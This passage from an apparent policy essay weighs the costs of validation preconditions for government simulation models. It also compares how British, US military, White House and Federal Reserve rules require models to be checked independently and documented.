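The case against these preconditions is that they would slow useful work. Li and colleagues spent 16 months and six rounds of design working on their evacuation tool with a university's safety team. The process involved five planners, but not the roughly 12,000 people whose behaviour the tool simulates. A government facing a new epidemic doesn't have 16 months. The preconditions also apply only to simulations, so a minister could avoid them by relying on intuition, which nobody validates.

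Luo and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments will adopt these simulations slowly anyway, and that an early failure could damage trust in them for decades, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in nuclear power. They don't estimate how much harm the delay would do. A reasonable compromise would be to require the record and independent validation for every important use, but vary the amount of participation with the stakes and the time available.

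### Official rules in 2026

Britain's rules come closest to covering policy simulations. The Government Analysis Function's 2025 guidance requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of government analysis. The amount of checking should grow with the stakes, the complexity and the novelty of the method, and urgent work has a separate procedure.

The previous edition also expected independent checks, but departments didn't always carry them out. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 models that departments considered critical to their work. In its case studies, the checker usually worked in the same team as the model's builder. In one department, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that had not been independently verified. The public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models in a sample.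 Practice may have improved since, but these results show that guidance alone isn't enough.

The American military's rules are weaker on independence. The DoD gives each service final authority over whether shared models represent its own forces accurately, so the Army judges simulations of the Army. The DoD's intelligence agency has that role for foreign forces. The DoD's instruction requires users to document a model's limitations and risks, but sets no general standard of accuracy.

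*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a White House executive order of May 2025, requires American civilian agencies to publish the models and code behind influential findings where practicable. They must also document how uncertainty passes through a model and be open about how likely its assumptions are. This would help outsiders check a policy simulation, but a political appointee in each agency oversees alleged violations, and the public has no right to enforce the order in court. The order covers military and security agencies only if their heads decide it should.

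The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are relevant to the decision. This guidance could conflict with minimax regret, under which one unlikely model can determine the choice. It should matter less for robust decision making, where people can examine an unlikely failure and decide to ignore it.

The Federal Reserve's guidance best describes what a good model checker needs, which is expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't penalise a bank just for ignoring it. Banks can compare many of their predictions with what happened, because thousands of borrowers repay or default every year. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so a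 bank that followed it fully would still have to write its own rules for language-model agents or an AI planner.
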